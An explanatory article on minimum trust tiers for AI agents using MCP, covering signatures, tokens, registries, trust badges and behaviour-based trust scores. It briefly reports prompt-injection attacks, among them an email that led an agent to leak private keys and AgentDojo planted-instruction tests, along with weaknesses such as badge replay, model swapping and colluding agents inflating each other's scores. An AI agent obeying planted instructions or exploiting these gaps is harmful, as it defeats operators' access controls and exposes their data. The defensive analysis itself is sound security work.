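# Minimum trust tiers for AI agents that read files and query databases

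## What a minimum trust tier is

A minimum trust tier is the lowest trust tier an AI agent can have and still get a service to carry out a particular request, such as opening a file or running a database query. The service assigns each agent a tier based on how well the agent has proved its identity, and sets a minimum tier for each function it offers. It refuses requests from agents below that minimum.

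Researchers wrote down a rule like this for military secrets in the 1970s, and Google has applied one to its employees' laptops and phones since the 2010s. People have only recently applied such rules to AI agents. Much of the detail comes from drafts and product documentation from 2026, which describe designs rather than test results.

### Agents, tool calls and MCP

An agent here is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal, with little supervision of each step. The model itself only produces output such as text, so to read a contract or look up an order, the agent must send a request to another program that can reach the data. Each such request is a tool call.

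Many agents make their tool calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to files, databases and other outside systems. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits.

A server, the program that provides access to the files or database, offers a set of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a list of the arguments it accepts. The client, the part of the agent's software that communicates with servers, sends a `tools/list` request to get that set. The model reads the descriptions, picks a tool and fills in the arguments. The client then sends a `tools/call` request, the server runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model as further input.

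Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. It does require servers to "implement proper access controls". It doesn't specify which controls are proper, and a minimum trust tier is one candidate.

### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

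Access control involves both authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorization, which establishes what that caller may do. People often confuse the two. There can be good reason to refuse a caller even when its identity is certain.

MCP's own error codes show the difference. Where a server uses the protocol's authorization scheme, the client presents an access token, a string that an authorization server issues and that names the actions it covers, for example `files:read`. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a request with no token or an invalid one must get the web's status code 401. A request with a valid token that does not stretch to the action, say a token for reading files that the client presents in order to write one, gets 403. (The official label of 401 is "Unauthorized", which has confused people for decades, since the usual trouble is that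 the caller has not authenticated.)

The MCP specification has a page on authorization, but the scheme it describes is optional, applies only to connections over HTTP, and deals with tokens and the actions they cover. MCP does not require servers to rank agents by how well they have proved who they are. Some descriptions go too far and suggest that MCP has no access control at all. CapiscIO, which sells a product that adds trust levels to MCP servers, writes in its documentation, *MCP Security*, that the protocol does not define who is calling a tool or whether they should have access. Farley (2026) claims that MCP has no built-in access control in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, an Internet-Draft, which is a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force and that expires after six months at most.

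Tokens also leave a gap in authentication. The ones MCP uses are bearer credentials, so any person or program that obtains one can use it, including a thief. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Fisher and Galluzzo point out that bearer tokens and fixed API keys therefore do not prove identity. They also describe people giving agents their own passwords, which makes the agent's actions indistinguishable from the person's. They want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to whoever operates it.

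### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets an agent show that it holds a secret without sending the secret. The agent's operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for it, generates two matching keys, which are in effect very long numbers. The agent keeps the private key, and anyone can have the public key.

To sign a request, the agent's software runs a fixed calculation on the request and the private key. This produces the signature, a short string sent with the request. (Ed25519, the method that Farley's draft requires implementations to support, produces 64-byte signatures.) The server then runs a second calculation on the request, the signature and the public key to check whether the signature is valid. The check fails if someone has altered even one character of the request or signed it with a different private key. Present computers have no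 practical way to work out the private key from the public one. An eavesdropper who copies the message gets a signature that is valid only for that request, rather than a bearer token that can be used for new requests until it expires.

A successful check means that a holder of the private key signed exactly this request. To identify that holder, the server must already have information from a separate source about whose public key it is using. For signed records of access decisions, Farley similarly requires the checking party to obtain the key "out of band", meaning from somewhere other than the record, because the signer controls everything inside the record, including any statement about whose key it is. Farley calls trust in such a statement "strictly worse than no signature at all", since it gives false assurance. Likewise, if a stranger sends an agent's request with the key needed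 to check its signature, the check will succeed but show only that the stranger holds the matching private key.

### The rule

With identity and permission apart, the rule is short. A server allows a call if and only if

tier(agent) ≥ minimum(tool, data) **and** permitted(agent, action, tool, data).

The left half compares two ranks, so the tiers must form a single ranking in which any two can be compared. The right half is ordinary authorization, which requires that someone has given this agent permission to take this action on this data. Both halves must hold, so a tier at or above the minimum is necessary for a call but not sufficient.

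The permission check and the tier check each cover a weakness in the other. If a server checked only permissions, and its list allowed a bookkeeping agent to read invoices, any program that claimed that agent's name or had stolen its token could read them too. A tier requirement blocks such a program unless it can also sign with the right key. If the server checked only tiers, every agent it recognised could read everything at or below its tier, so the bookkeeping agent could browse personnel files. Better proof of identity doesn't fix excessive permissions, a long-standing problem that Fisher and Galluzzo expect agents to make worse, because an agent with a broad instruction tries many routes to its goal and may use tools or data that nobody expected it to touch.

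Both vendors' documents include working versions of the left half. In CapiscIO's code, the line `@guard(min_trust_level=2)` above a function named `read_database` prevents agents below level 2 from running it. The matching write function has a minimum of 3. Farley gives the record of an agent in the tier "signed-known" being refused a tool named `delete_database`, whose minimum is "privileged", with the reason code `tier_insufficient`. In these examples, the minimum is set for each tool. The rule above lets it depend on the data too, since the same file-reading tool may open both a press release and the payroll.

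### One server, three agents

A company might run an MCP server with three tools: `search_help` searches its public help articles, `read_file` opens documents in a folder of contracts, and `query_orders` looks up customer orders in a database. The company uses two tiers, with names from Farley's draft. The lower tier is "unknown", and the higher is "signed-known", for an agent whose signature verifies under a key the company already recognises. The company sets the minimum tier at unknown for `search_help` and at signed-known for `read_file` and `query_orders`.

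Three agents send requests to a company. Agent A does not sign its requests. Agent B signs them, but with a key the company has never seen. Agent C signs them with a key on the company's register. A and B are both in the unknown tier, and C is in the signed-known tier.

| Agent | `search_help` (minimum: unknown) | `read_file` (minimum: signed-known) | `query_orders` (minimum: signed-known) |
|---|---|---|---|
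| A: no signature, unknown | Runs; anyone may search | Refused on tier | Refused on tier |
| B: unrecognised key, unknown | Runs; anyone may search | Refused on tier | Refused on tier |
| C: registered key, signed-known | Runs; anyone may search | Tier met; runs only if C may read the contracts folder | Tier met; runs only if C may query orders |

In the first column, the articles are public, the company permits every caller to search them, and the lowest tier meets the minimum. All three agents therefore get their results, and C's better standing gives it no advantage.

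A's two refusals are easy to follow. The company also has reason to refuse B, even though B's signatures are mathematically as good as C's, because anyone can generate a key pair in a moment, then discard it and generate another after misbehaving. The company can tell from B's signature that today's caller holds the same key as yesterday's, but not whose agent it is or whom to contact when something goes wrong. If the company later satisfies itself about B's operator and registers the key, B moves up to signed-known without any change to its software. A tier describes an agent's standing with one checking party, so B may well be signed-known at another firm.

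The right half of the rule decides the two remaining cells, C with the contracts and C with the orders. If the company has given C permission to read the contracts folder and nothing more, `read_file` runs and `query_orders` does not, although C's tier meets the minimum for both. Unlike A, which was refused because it lacks a recognised key, C needs someone at the company to decide that it has a reason to query customer orders.

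### Clearances, devices and proofs of identity

The comparison in the rule goes back to military computing. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), written at MITRE, an American research organisation, set out a mathematical model of computer security. The model that grew from this report gives each user a clearance and each document a classification. According to a set of study notes titled *Bell LaPadula* (2019), a user can read a document only if its classification is no higher than their clearance and they also have "discretionary" access, which is permission for that particular document. An officer with a secret clearance therefore cannot read every secret file, and the tier rule works in essentially the same way.

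The Bell-LaPadula model ranked people and documents. A person's clearance follows an investigation into their reliability, while a signed-known tier requires only a key match, which reveals much less. The model also let users write only to documents classified at their own level or higher, so that secrets could not pass into less protected files. CapiscIO's example instead demands a higher level for writing than for reading, which protects a database against damage rather than leaks.

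The phrase "minimum trust tier" was in use at Google by 2016. Ward (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, had described the company's plan to stop treating its internal network as privileged and to move its corporate applications onto the open internet. Google then needed another way to decide which devices could open which applications. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016), in *BeyondCorp*, explain that each resource "is associated with a minimum trust tier required for access," and that a device's own tier must be "equal to or greater than" that minimum. They give the example of a catering firm, whose delivery crew needs only a low tier to look up the address of a wedding and doesn't need access to the billing system.

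BeyondCorp ranked devices using a program named the Trust Inferer, which assigned each one a tier based on dozens of facts, such as whether its disk was encrypted and whether it had the latest security patches. A laptop that had missed some minor patches could drop to an intermediate tier and lose access to a few applications, and one that its owner had reported stolen could lose access to all of them. Here too, the tier was only part of the decision. *Mobility best practice in connected workspaces* (Janosko and La Prairie, 2017) reports that Google verified the user's credentials as well as the device's state, and that a service could have one minimum tier for reading and another for writing.

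Part of Google's experience counts against a tier like signed-known. Google at first issued certificates, which are signed statements tying a key to a device, only to machines it trusted, so a valid certificate was proof of trust. It gave this up because new evidence about a machine might not be considered until the next certificate was issued, perhaps a year later, and the only response to a machine that had fallen out of compliance was to revoke its certificate, which cut off all its access (Google, 2019). Under the new model, the certificate only identifies the device, and a separate system decides how far to trust it, as often as needed. A scheme whose top tier is signed-known looks more like the model Google abandoned, because recognizing the key settles the tier without any evidence about the agent's current condition. The company in the example can still withdraw C's permissions one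 at a time, which partly answers the objection.

Google began with four tiers but cut them to three because employees could not work out which one they needed to reach the systems they used. Google (2019) adds that services required the highest tier by default. These are a company's accounts of its own system, and they concern machines that it owned or could at least inspect, whereas a company can inspect much less of an outside agent.

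The third ancestor is the assurance level, a grade of confidence in a person's claim about who they are. It is the central concept in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), also known as SP 800-63, which apply to people who use US government systems over a network. *NIST SP 800-63A-4* (Temoshok, Choong et al., 2025) defines three levels for identity proofing, the step at which a person produces evidence such as documents. *NIST SP 800-63B-4* (Temoshok et al., 2025) defines three more for login. Another set covers federation, in which one organisation relies on another's statements about a user.

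NIST once used a single scale. Maler, a consultant on digital identity, quotes the 2017 revision of NIST's guidelines, which retired the "level of assurance" as "a single ordinal" and told agencies to choose the levels separately. Separate levels would suit agent B, whose equivalent of a login is as strong as C's but which has had no identity proofing. The company's ladder combines those two facts into one label, "unknown", which it also gives to A, an agent that has proved nothing. The lost detail hardly matters when deciding whether to let either agent into a contracts folder, since neither should get in. It matters more when deciding what would move B up.

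The guidelines do not cover agents, and NIST's work on agents is at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST was still asking companies what they use agents for, which risks worry them and what support they see for protocols such as MCP (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026).

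## How an agent proves its identity

Agent C reached the signed-known tier because its signature verified under a key on the company's register. Someone must first create the keys, tell the company which one is C's, decide which parts of a request to sign, and plan for copied requests and stolen keys. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) covers each of these for MCP messages, so the steps below follow C's request for a customer's orders through that design. *MCPS* is an Internet-Draft by a single author at a security company, CyberSecAI.

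### A signed request, step by step

C's software starts by generating a key pair on its own machine. The draft forbids it to send the private key anywhere.

C's operator then registers the public key, either directly with the company, as in the earlier example, or with a registry that many companies trust. A registry needs evidence of who is registering, and a common form is control of a web domain. Under CapiscIO's *RFC-002* (2025) ("RFC" is the company's own label, unrelated to the IETF's numbered standards), the registry sends the operator a random token. The operator publishes the token and a fingerprint of the agent's public key on its website or in its domain's DNS records, and the registry looks them up. Only someone who controls the domain can do this, so the result ties the key to the domain. It applies only to that exact name, so proof for `api.acme.com` is not valid for `acme.com`.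 In Sharif's design, the registry then signs a "passport" containing the agent's name, its public key and an expiry date.

The request itself is a short piece of JSON text that names the tool and gives its arguments. Two programs can write the same data in slightly different ways. JavaScript writes the number 1.0 as `1` and Python keeps it as `1.0`, which is enough to make a sound signature fail. C's software therefore rewrites the message in a standard form and computes its hash, a short string that comes out completely different if even one character of the message changes. It then signs four things together:

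signature = Sign(private key, {hash of message, passport number, time, nonce}).

The nonce is 16 random bytes that C's software generates for this message and never reuses. Since the hash covers the arguments, an attacker who intercepts the request cannot turn a query about one customer into a query about another. The message carries the signature in an extra field, which servers ignore if they don't support the scheme.

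When C's request arrives, the server first checks the time and the nonce, because these checks take little computation. It then looks up C's passport and checks that it hasn't expired and that it names this server. Next, the server determines how far to trust the passport and rejects C if that level is below its minimum. If C meets the minimum, the server recomputes the hash and checks the signature against the public key in the passport.

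To enforce the rule that the passport must name this server, the server has to match the passport's "origin" against its own address. But the draft also requires the registry to confirm that the agent owns that origin before issuing a passport. Together, these rules let an agent call only servers at addresses it controls, which excludes the outside agents whose identity a company most needs to check. Separate fields for the agent's home address and the server's address would fix this.

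A valid signature doesn't prevent a replay, in which an attacker resends a copy of an earlier request. An attacker who finds C's request in a log could send it again three minutes later and receive the customer's current orders. To prevent this, the server keeps a list of the nonces it has seen and refuses any request that repeats one. The signature also includes the time, which lets the server discard old nonces. By default, it rejects messages more than five minutes old, with an extra minute allowed for differences between clocks, so it has to remember six minutes of nonces. An agent that sends 100 requests a minute would add 600 nonces of 32 characters each, or less than 20 kilobytes.

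A server that follows the draft's steps in order looks for the nonce near the start and stores it at the end. If two copies of a request arrive at the same instant, both may pass the check before the nonce is stored. A company with several servers also needs them to share the list of stored nonces, or an attacker can replay to one server a request that another has already received.

If the operator suspects that someone has C's private key, it generates a new key pair and asks the registry for a new passport. The new passport includes a hash of the old key so that the registry can find and revoke every passport that used it. However, Sharif's verification steps include a revocation check only at the draft's highest level, L4, so a server working at a lower level could keep accepting the stolen key until the old passport expires. If the company keeps C's key on its own register, it can revoke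 the key by deleting the entry, provided that all its servers consult that register.

### What "known" adds

Agent B, whose key the company doesn't recognise, could also sign its own passport. Sharif places every self-signed passport at the lowest level, L0, whatever level is written in it, and does the same with passports from registries the server doesn't recognise. Similarly, CapiscIO requires a live service to refuse self-signed badges unless it explicitly trusts the key that signed them.

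So "known" always comes from a list that the checking party keeps, either of agents' keys or of registries whose word it accepts. The company can strike an agent off the list, but if registering under a new name costs nothing, the operator can return the next day with a different known agent. A domain check raises the price only slightly, since a new domain costs a few dollars. (CapiscIO grades its checks in five levels, the highest of which includes a manual review and a legal agreement.)

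Recognizing an agent does not show whether it will behave well. Sharif points out that a malicious author can put a valid signature on a malicious tool description. In the same way, a malicious agent can send a validly signed request.

### Bearer credentials and proofs of possession

An agent can identify itself without a signature by sending an API key, a long string that a service issues once and then accepts from anyone who presents it. API keys often stay valid until someone replaces them. If five agents share a key, the server cannot tell them apart, and the operator cannot revoke one agent's access without cutting off the other four. A bearer token usually expires sooner and permits fewer actions.

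The alternative to both is proof of possession, in which the sender must also sign with a private key. Mutual TLS does this when a connection opens. In ordinary TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents one and signs part of the opening exchange. The proof covers only what is sent over that connection. If a company's load balancer ends the encrypted connection and forwards requests to the MCP server, the server must rely on the balancer to identify the caller.

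DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", attaches the proof to each web request instead. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the client's public key into the access token. With every request, the client sends the token and a freshly signed note containing the request's method and web address, the time and a unique number. A thief with only the token cannot produce the note. The IETF's *RFC 9449*, which defines DPoP, describes it as "defense in depth" against leaked tokens and requires that it be used with HTTPS. *Implement a secure MCP server using OAuth DPoP and Duende identity provider* (damienbod, 2025) provides code for an MCP server that requires DPoP tokens. This developer's demonstration shows that DPoP can work with MCP, but it shows little about how many servers use it.

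Both *MCPS* and DPoP sign every request, though Sharif contrasts them on the ground that *MCPS* signs each message and not just each session. They differ in that DPoP signs the method and address but not the body of the request. Since an MCP client sends its tool calls as POST requests to one address, the DPoP proof for a search of the help pages looks the same as the proof for a customer query, apart from its time and number. A compromised proxy could swap one call for the other and still pass DPoP's check, but the swapped call would fail Sharif's signature check.

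HTTP Message Signatures, the IETF's RFC 9421, let the signer choose which parts of a web request to cover, including a hash of the body. The server therefore has to check that the signature covers the parts it relies on, as well as that the signature is valid. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is adapting the standard to crawlers and agents that visit websites. The operator publishes its public keys at a fixed place on its own domain, and each request carries a pointer to those keys and a signature with an expiry time. A website can then confirm that a visitor claiming to be a certain company's agent holds one of that company's keys. Until now, many sites have relied on the user-agent header, a line of text in which any program can claim to be any other. The minimum signature in the group's drafts covers the name of the site but not the body, so an operator would want to sign more for a tool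 call.

SPIFFE, a standard for workload identities (identities for running programs), solves the earlier problem of how a program gets its first credential without a person putting a secret in it. A trusted component on each machine uses the operating system to check facts about a program, such as which container it runs in, and issues a short-lived certificate if they match what the operator registered. The program can then use the certificate for mutual TLS. AI-Auth, a draft written for the IETF (2026), proposes that agents use SPIFFE together with OAuth, the framework behind MCP's tokens, instead of a new system built for agents. When an agent calls from outside the company, the company still has to decide whether to trust the SPIFFE system of the agent's operator.

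| Credential | What someone can do with a copy | What the server learns |
|---|---|---|
| API key | Anything the key allows, until someone replaces it | Which account or customer the key belongs to |
| Bearer token | Anything the token allows, until it expires | What the issuer put in it, often a user and a client |
| Mutual TLS certificate | Nothing without the private key | Who opened the connection |
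| DPoP token and proof | Nothing further, if the server rejects used proofs | That the sender holds the key tied to the token |
| Web Bot Auth signature | Perhaps other requests to the same site until it expires, if it covers only the site's name | Which domain publishes the key |
| SPIFFE certificate | Nothing without the private key (SPIFFE's token form is a bearer credential) | Which program is running, and on whose systems |

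### The CapiscIO badge

CapiscIO's trust badge looks like a proof of possession, but in use it is a bearer token. It is a short text that the company's registry signs and the agent attaches to its requests. In version 1.4 of the specification, from January 2026, the main fields, or "claims", are these:

| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
| `jti` | A serial number, for revoking the badge and for logs |
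| `iss`, `sub` | The registry that issued it, and the agent it describes |
| `aud` | The services that may accept it (optional) |
| `iat`, `exp` | When it begins and when it expires |
| `key` | The agent's public key |
| `level`, inside `vc` | How thoroughly the registry checked the agent |
| `ial` | 0 if the registry checked only the account, 1 if it also checked control of the key |

A badge lasts five minutes by default and an hour at most. At the default, an agent in constant use needs about 12 badges an hour, and its software can renew them automatically.

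The two values of `ial` correspond to two ways of getting a badge. In account-based issuance, the requester logs in to the registry with an account's API key and requests a badge for one of that account's agents. The registry copies the agent's public key from its own records into the badge. It does not check whether the requester holds the matching private key, so the badge shows only that someone with access to the account requested it.

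CapiscIO's *RFC-003* (2025) describes the stricter way. The agent requests a challenge and receives a random string, valid for five minutes by default. It signs the string with its private key and returns a proof that is valid for at most one minute. The registry runs 24 checks, including that the challenge hasn't been used before and that the key appears in the agent's published record. It marks the challenge as used in an indivisible operation, which avoids the problem with simultaneous copies described above. The resulting badge includes an extra claim, `cnf`, that identifies the key the agent proved it held.

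The stricter way helps against someone who steals the account's API key, since that person also needs the agent's private key to obtain badges. But according to the specification, a thief can still replay a stolen badge of either kind unless the service also requires a signature on each request, and CapiscIO leaves the format of that signature to a future document. The signature on the badge comes from the registry, which made it minutes earlier. An agent that presents a badge and signs nothing itself therefore doesn't meet the definition of signed-known used here, even if its badge has `ial` 1.

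Suppose a thief copies a badge the moment the registry issues it, and the company's server allows 100 queries a minute. If the badge lasts five minutes, the thief can make 500 queries before it expires. Servers also accept a badge for up to 60 seconds after it expires, to allow for clocks that disagree, which raises the total to 600. With a badge that lasts the full hour, the total is 6,100. One loosely written query can return an entire table, so how much the thief can take also depends on the limits on each query.

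For account-based issuance, *RFC-002* requires the account's API key or a logged-in session, while *RFC-003* also accepts an existing badge. A registry that followed *RFC-003* on this point might let a thief get around the five-minute limit by repeatedly exchanging a stolen badge for a fresh one until someone noticed.

CapiscIO also supports revoking a single badge, or all of an agent's badges by disabling the agent. A server that checks every badge against the registry detects a revocation immediately. A server that uses a stored list may be up to five minutes out of date, and by then a default badge has expired or nearly expired. Revoking a single badge is therefore mostly useful for long-lived badges. Disabling the agent, unlike revoking one badge, also stops its next badge from working.

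### What MCP's own authorization identifies

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has an optional authorization scheme for web connections. It uses OAuth 2.1, a framework that lets a user give a program limited access to a service without handing over a password. Under MCP's July 2026 rules, when an agent's client contacts the company's MCP server without a token, the server refuses the request and provides an address where the client can find out which authorization server issues the tokens it needs. The client presents a client ID to that authorization server. The user logs in through a browser window and approves the request, and the client receives a code that it exchanges for a token. The client must send this token with every request to the MCP server. The MCP server must reject any token that the authorization server did not issue specifically for it, which stops a dishonest server from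 reusing its visitors' tokens elsewhere.

The login identifies the user, while the client ID identifies the client software with less certainty. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) says that a client new to a server should use a web address as its ID. The address leads to a short document that lists the client's name and the places where it may receive codes. An earlier Model Context Protocol proposal for this change explains that "trust flows from the client's domain, not prior registration".

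The client may prove that it holds a key, but it doesn't have to. In the specification's sample document, the authentication method is `none` and the codes go to an address on the user's own computer. Another program on that computer could present the same client ID and wait at the same address, and the user would see the genuine client's name on the approval page.

None of this identifies the agent. If a user runs one agent to draft emails and another to read contracts through the same client, the company may see the same user and client ID for both. The rules let an operator get closer by registering each agent as a separate client with its own key. Even then, the agent proves that it holds the key only when it collects its token, and it then sends the MCP server a bearer token. The specification's list of the standards it builds on includes the one for bearer tokens but not DPoP.

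The July revision made the scheme safer without changing this. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, reviews the revision's six changes, such as a requirement that clients check which authorization server a response came from, and finds no fundamentally new concepts. AI-Auth, the draft that recommends SPIFFE, is stricter about agents that act for someone else. It requires the IETF's proposed systems to preserve the user's identity alongside the agent's for access decisions and audit records. A company would then know that C was asking and on whose behalf.

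Many servers may not check an agent's identity at all. Sharif cites research by TapAuth that scanned 518 MCP servers in production and found that 41 per cent, or about 212, had no authentication. Sharif's draft doesn't include how TapAuth chose the servers or what they offered, and a server of public help articles doesn't need authentication. The scan also didn't measure how many agents share keys or impersonate one another.

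### Local servers and where the key is kept

An MCP server can also run on the same computer as the agent. The client starts it like any other program, and the two exchange text through the server's standard input and output. They don't use web requests, so they have no header to hold a token or a DPoP proof. The Model Context Protocol advises such servers not to use the OAuth scheme and to take credentials from the environment, meaning the settings a program receives when it starts. Those credentials typically give the server access to a database or an outside service, but they don't identify the agent that is calling the server.

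Sharif's signature still works in this setting because it is part of the message. EPOP, a July draft written for the IETF (2026), instead binds the token and the proof of possession into one package that can be sent over connections other than HTTP. Its examples include MCP. How much either method helps on a single computer depends on who can read the private key. If the agent, the server and an intruder's program all run under the same user account, the intruder may be able to copy the key and sign as the agent.

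Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, argue that agents' keys are normally kept in plain files, environment settings or memory, where any tool the agent calls can also read them. They cite an attack on OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, in which an email containing instructions for the agent was used to extract private keys in under five minutes. Software vaults reduce this exposure, but the key still has to pass through ordinary memory at some point.

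Their remedy is a hardware keystore, a chip or smart card that generates and keeps the private key and returns only signatures. They tried it with a software imitation of such a device and with a real security chip. An intruder who takes over the computer cannot steal the key, but may still be able to have the chip sign things while they have access.

### What a signature cannot identify

C's signature doesn't show which AI model chose the request. C's operator could replace the model with a cheaper or less careful one and keep using the same key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious version of this, in which an operator registers an agent properly, builds up a good reputation and then secretly swaps the model. The paper points out that SPIFFE wouldn't detect the swap, because it verifies the machine or container and not the model's weights,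 the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

One proposal is to add a fingerprint of the model to the agent's identity and to watch the agent's behaviour for signs that the model has been swapped. But many agents call a model that another company runs, so their operators don't have the weights to fingerprint. Even when they do, a remote server receives only the fingerprint that the agent sends, and needs separate evidence that it matches the model in use.

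The key also doesn't verify the prompt, the written instructions that tell the model its job. An operator can rewrite the prompt between two requests, and both requests will verify under the same key. A server could ask for a signed hash of the prompt, but that would show only that the text had changed, and the text also changes legitimately whenever the agent reads a document.

Proving that the operator intended a request is harder still. Sambrook and Sovio point out that once an agent has a session with a hardware keystore, the hardware can't distinguish a request the operator wanted from one that an attacker planted in a document. They tested this with AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which attackers hide instructions in material that agents read. Without the additional checks they propose, the attacks succeeded in 18.1 per cent of 144 trials on three models. The fourth model they tested never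 followed planted instructions, so the rate across all four would be lower. The hardware worked correctly in every trial, and a server checking the resulting signatures would have found them valid.

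## How an agent is placed in a tier

A valid signature shows that an agent holds a particular key. To apply a minimum tier, the company's server also needs the agent's rank, and someone has to set the criteria for ranking. Current systems rank agents mainly by vetted identity or track record. For vetted identity, a registry or the company itself checks who runs the agent. For track record, software observes what the agent does and raises or lowers its rank.

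### From unknown to privileged

Farley, whose tier names the earlier example borrowed, uses both grounds in a single ladder:

| Tier | What the agent needs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Nothing; this is the default for anonymous connections | Nobody needs to |
| Signed-known | A valid signed manifest, a short identity document containing its public key | The server, by checking the signature |
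| Evidenced | Signed records that show a history of trustworthy behaviour | Left open, as is the amount of evidence |
| Privileged | An explicit grant of access, typically after a check of a contract or of membership in an organisation | The person or organisation granting access |

Farley's draft defines signed-known more loosely than the example does. In the example, agent B stayed in the unknown tier because its key wasn't on the company's register. Under Farley's definition, B could reach signed-known by presenting a manifest signed with its own key, which the draft describes as a "pseudonymous but consistent" identity. If a company used this definition and set signed-known as the minimum tier for its contracts, only its permission list would keep strangers out.

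The tiers also measure different things. The lower two concern identity, the third concerns behaviour, and the fourth is a decision to grant access, which belongs in the permission half of the rule. A contractor's new agent can be "privileged" on its first day, so it can outrank an agent with a year of clean records and meet a minimum of "evidenced" without any evidence of how it behaves.

An agent's tier can change in only one direction during a session, but Farley doesn't specify which. If tiers can only rise, a server has to end the session to demote an agent it catches misbehaving. If they can only fall, an agent that connected anonymously needs a new session before its manifest can raise its tier.

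ScopeBlind, Farley's company, applies these tiers to MCP servers in its software *protect-mcp*. In a version from about April 2026, an administrator could set a minimum tier for each tool, but the standard command-line setup didn't read agents' manifests or assign tiers. Every session stayed at unknown unless a developer wrote code to change it. An administrator who set a minimum of signed-known and turned on enforcement would have locked out every agent, even those with valid keys. ScopeBlind documents this gap, and later versions may have closed it.

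### Checking who runs the agent

CapiscIO's five levels rest on vetted identity alone. For levels 1 to 4, its registry does the checking:

| Level | What the registry checks | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| 0, self-signed | Nothing | Local development and demonstrations |
| 1, registered | That the operator has an account; a domain check is optional | Development and internal agents |
| 2, domain validated | Also that the operator controls a web domain | Production, including other businesses' agents |
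| 3, organisation validated | Also that the organisation exists, for example in a register of legal entities | High-trust production |
| 4, extended validated | Also a manual review and a legal agreement with CapiscIO | Regulated industries |

These levels measure how well the registry knows the operator. The badge's `ial` field, described earlier, separately records how well the registry checked the key. A badge with level 4 and `ial` 0 describes the agent of a thoroughly vetted organisation, but anyone who had stolen that organisation's API key could have obtained the badge. CapiscIO advises issuers to check the key by default from level 2 upwards, but permits badges without that check for compatibility with older systems. A server that sets a minimum level therefore also needs to set a minimum `ial`.

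Level 2 is supposed to include everything in level 1, but an operator can get level 2 badges without a registry account by proving control of a domain, receiving a grant that lasts up to 90 days, and exchanging the grant for badges. CapiscIO's own hosted registry does require an account to start the domain check. CapiscIO marks badges obtained through such a grant "anonymous_dv", but a server that compares only the level will treat them like any other level 2 badge.

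CapiscIO took the names of its top three levels from the certificates that websites use for HTTPS. The history of those certificates helps show what checking a legal entity achieves. In 2007, the CA/Browser Forum, an association of browser makers and certificate authorities, published rules for extended-validation certificates. Before issuing one, an authority had to confirm that the company legally existed and that the applicant could act for it. Browsers then displayed the company's name in green beside the web address. The forum stated in its guidelines that a certificate gave no assurance that the company was honest or safe to do business with.

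Carroll (2017), in *Extended Validation Is Broken*, showed that a company could pass the check and still be mistaken for another. He registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained a genuine extended-validation certificate for it. The well-known payments firm of that name is a Delaware company, but browsers displayed the same company name for his page as for the firm's. He spent $177 and less than an hour of his time. None of the checks had failed, since his company existed and he was entitled to act for it.

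People also paid little attention to the name. In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) removed the name for some Chrome users and found no meaningful change in what those users did. Chrome and Firefox moved the name out of the address bar that autumn.

Inattention is less of a problem for agents, because a server that compares levels does so on every request. Carroll's trick is a bigger problem, because a newly formed shell company could pass a legal-entity check under a familiar name. A server should therefore match the company's registration number or domain, not its name. Vetting gives almost no information about whether an agent will misbehave, but it does give the server's owner somebody to contact, and perhaps sue, if it does.

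### Scoring what the agent does

An agent's track record can determine its tier. In Microsoft's *Adding Governance and Trust to MCP Servers*, a guide to the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, each agent starts with a score of 500 on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The score places the agent in one of five tiers: untrusted (below 300), probationary (300 to 499), standard (500 to 699), trusted (700 to 899) or verified partner (900 or more). The score has five dimensions: competence, integrity, availability, predictability and transparency. A success adds 10 points to competence, a failure subtracts 20 from integrity, and a timeout subtracts 10 from availability. A partial success adds 5 to the overall score only.

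In the guide, the minimum score for a database tool is 600. How many successes an agent needs to reach it depends on how the toolkit combines the dimensions, and Microsoft's description of the score doesn't include a formula. The agent needs 10 successes if each change is added directly to the total, or 50 if the total is the mean of the five dimensions, since each success then adds only 2.

The first reading fits the rest of the guide better. Under the second, 50 successes would bring competence to its maximum of 1,000 but leave the total at 600. None of the listed outcomes raises the other four dimensions, so an agent could never become trusted by succeeding at tasks. With a plain mean, a partial success also could not change the total without changing a dimension.

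On the first reading, suppose an agent succeeds at a share *p* of its tasks and fails at the rest. Its average gain per task is

10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20,

which is positive whenever *p* is above two-thirds. An agent that fails three tasks in ten therefore gains one point per task on average. It becomes trusted after about 200 tasks and a verified partner after about 400, without ever improving. The score measures how long the agent has been around as well as how good it is.

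An agent's tier also depends on who reports the outcomes. The tool that records an interaction takes the other agent's identifier, the outcome and some details, but no proof that the interaction happened. If two agents with the same owner could both reach the tool, each could report successes by the other.

A second guide to the toolkit, Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, describes a different score with the same tier names. It weights policy compliance and security posture at 25 per cent each, output quality at 20 per cent, and resource efficiency and collaboration health at 15 per cent each. Every measure is a moving average:

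new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × latest result.

This means an agent can't keep raising its score by simply continuing to work. If it fails three tasks in ten, its output quality score settles at around 0.7. The tiers begin at different scores in the two guides. The standard tier starts at 400 here, so an agent with 450 points is standard under one guide and probationary under the other. By default, the second guide's software revokes an agent whose score falls below 300, although its probationary tier extends down to 200.

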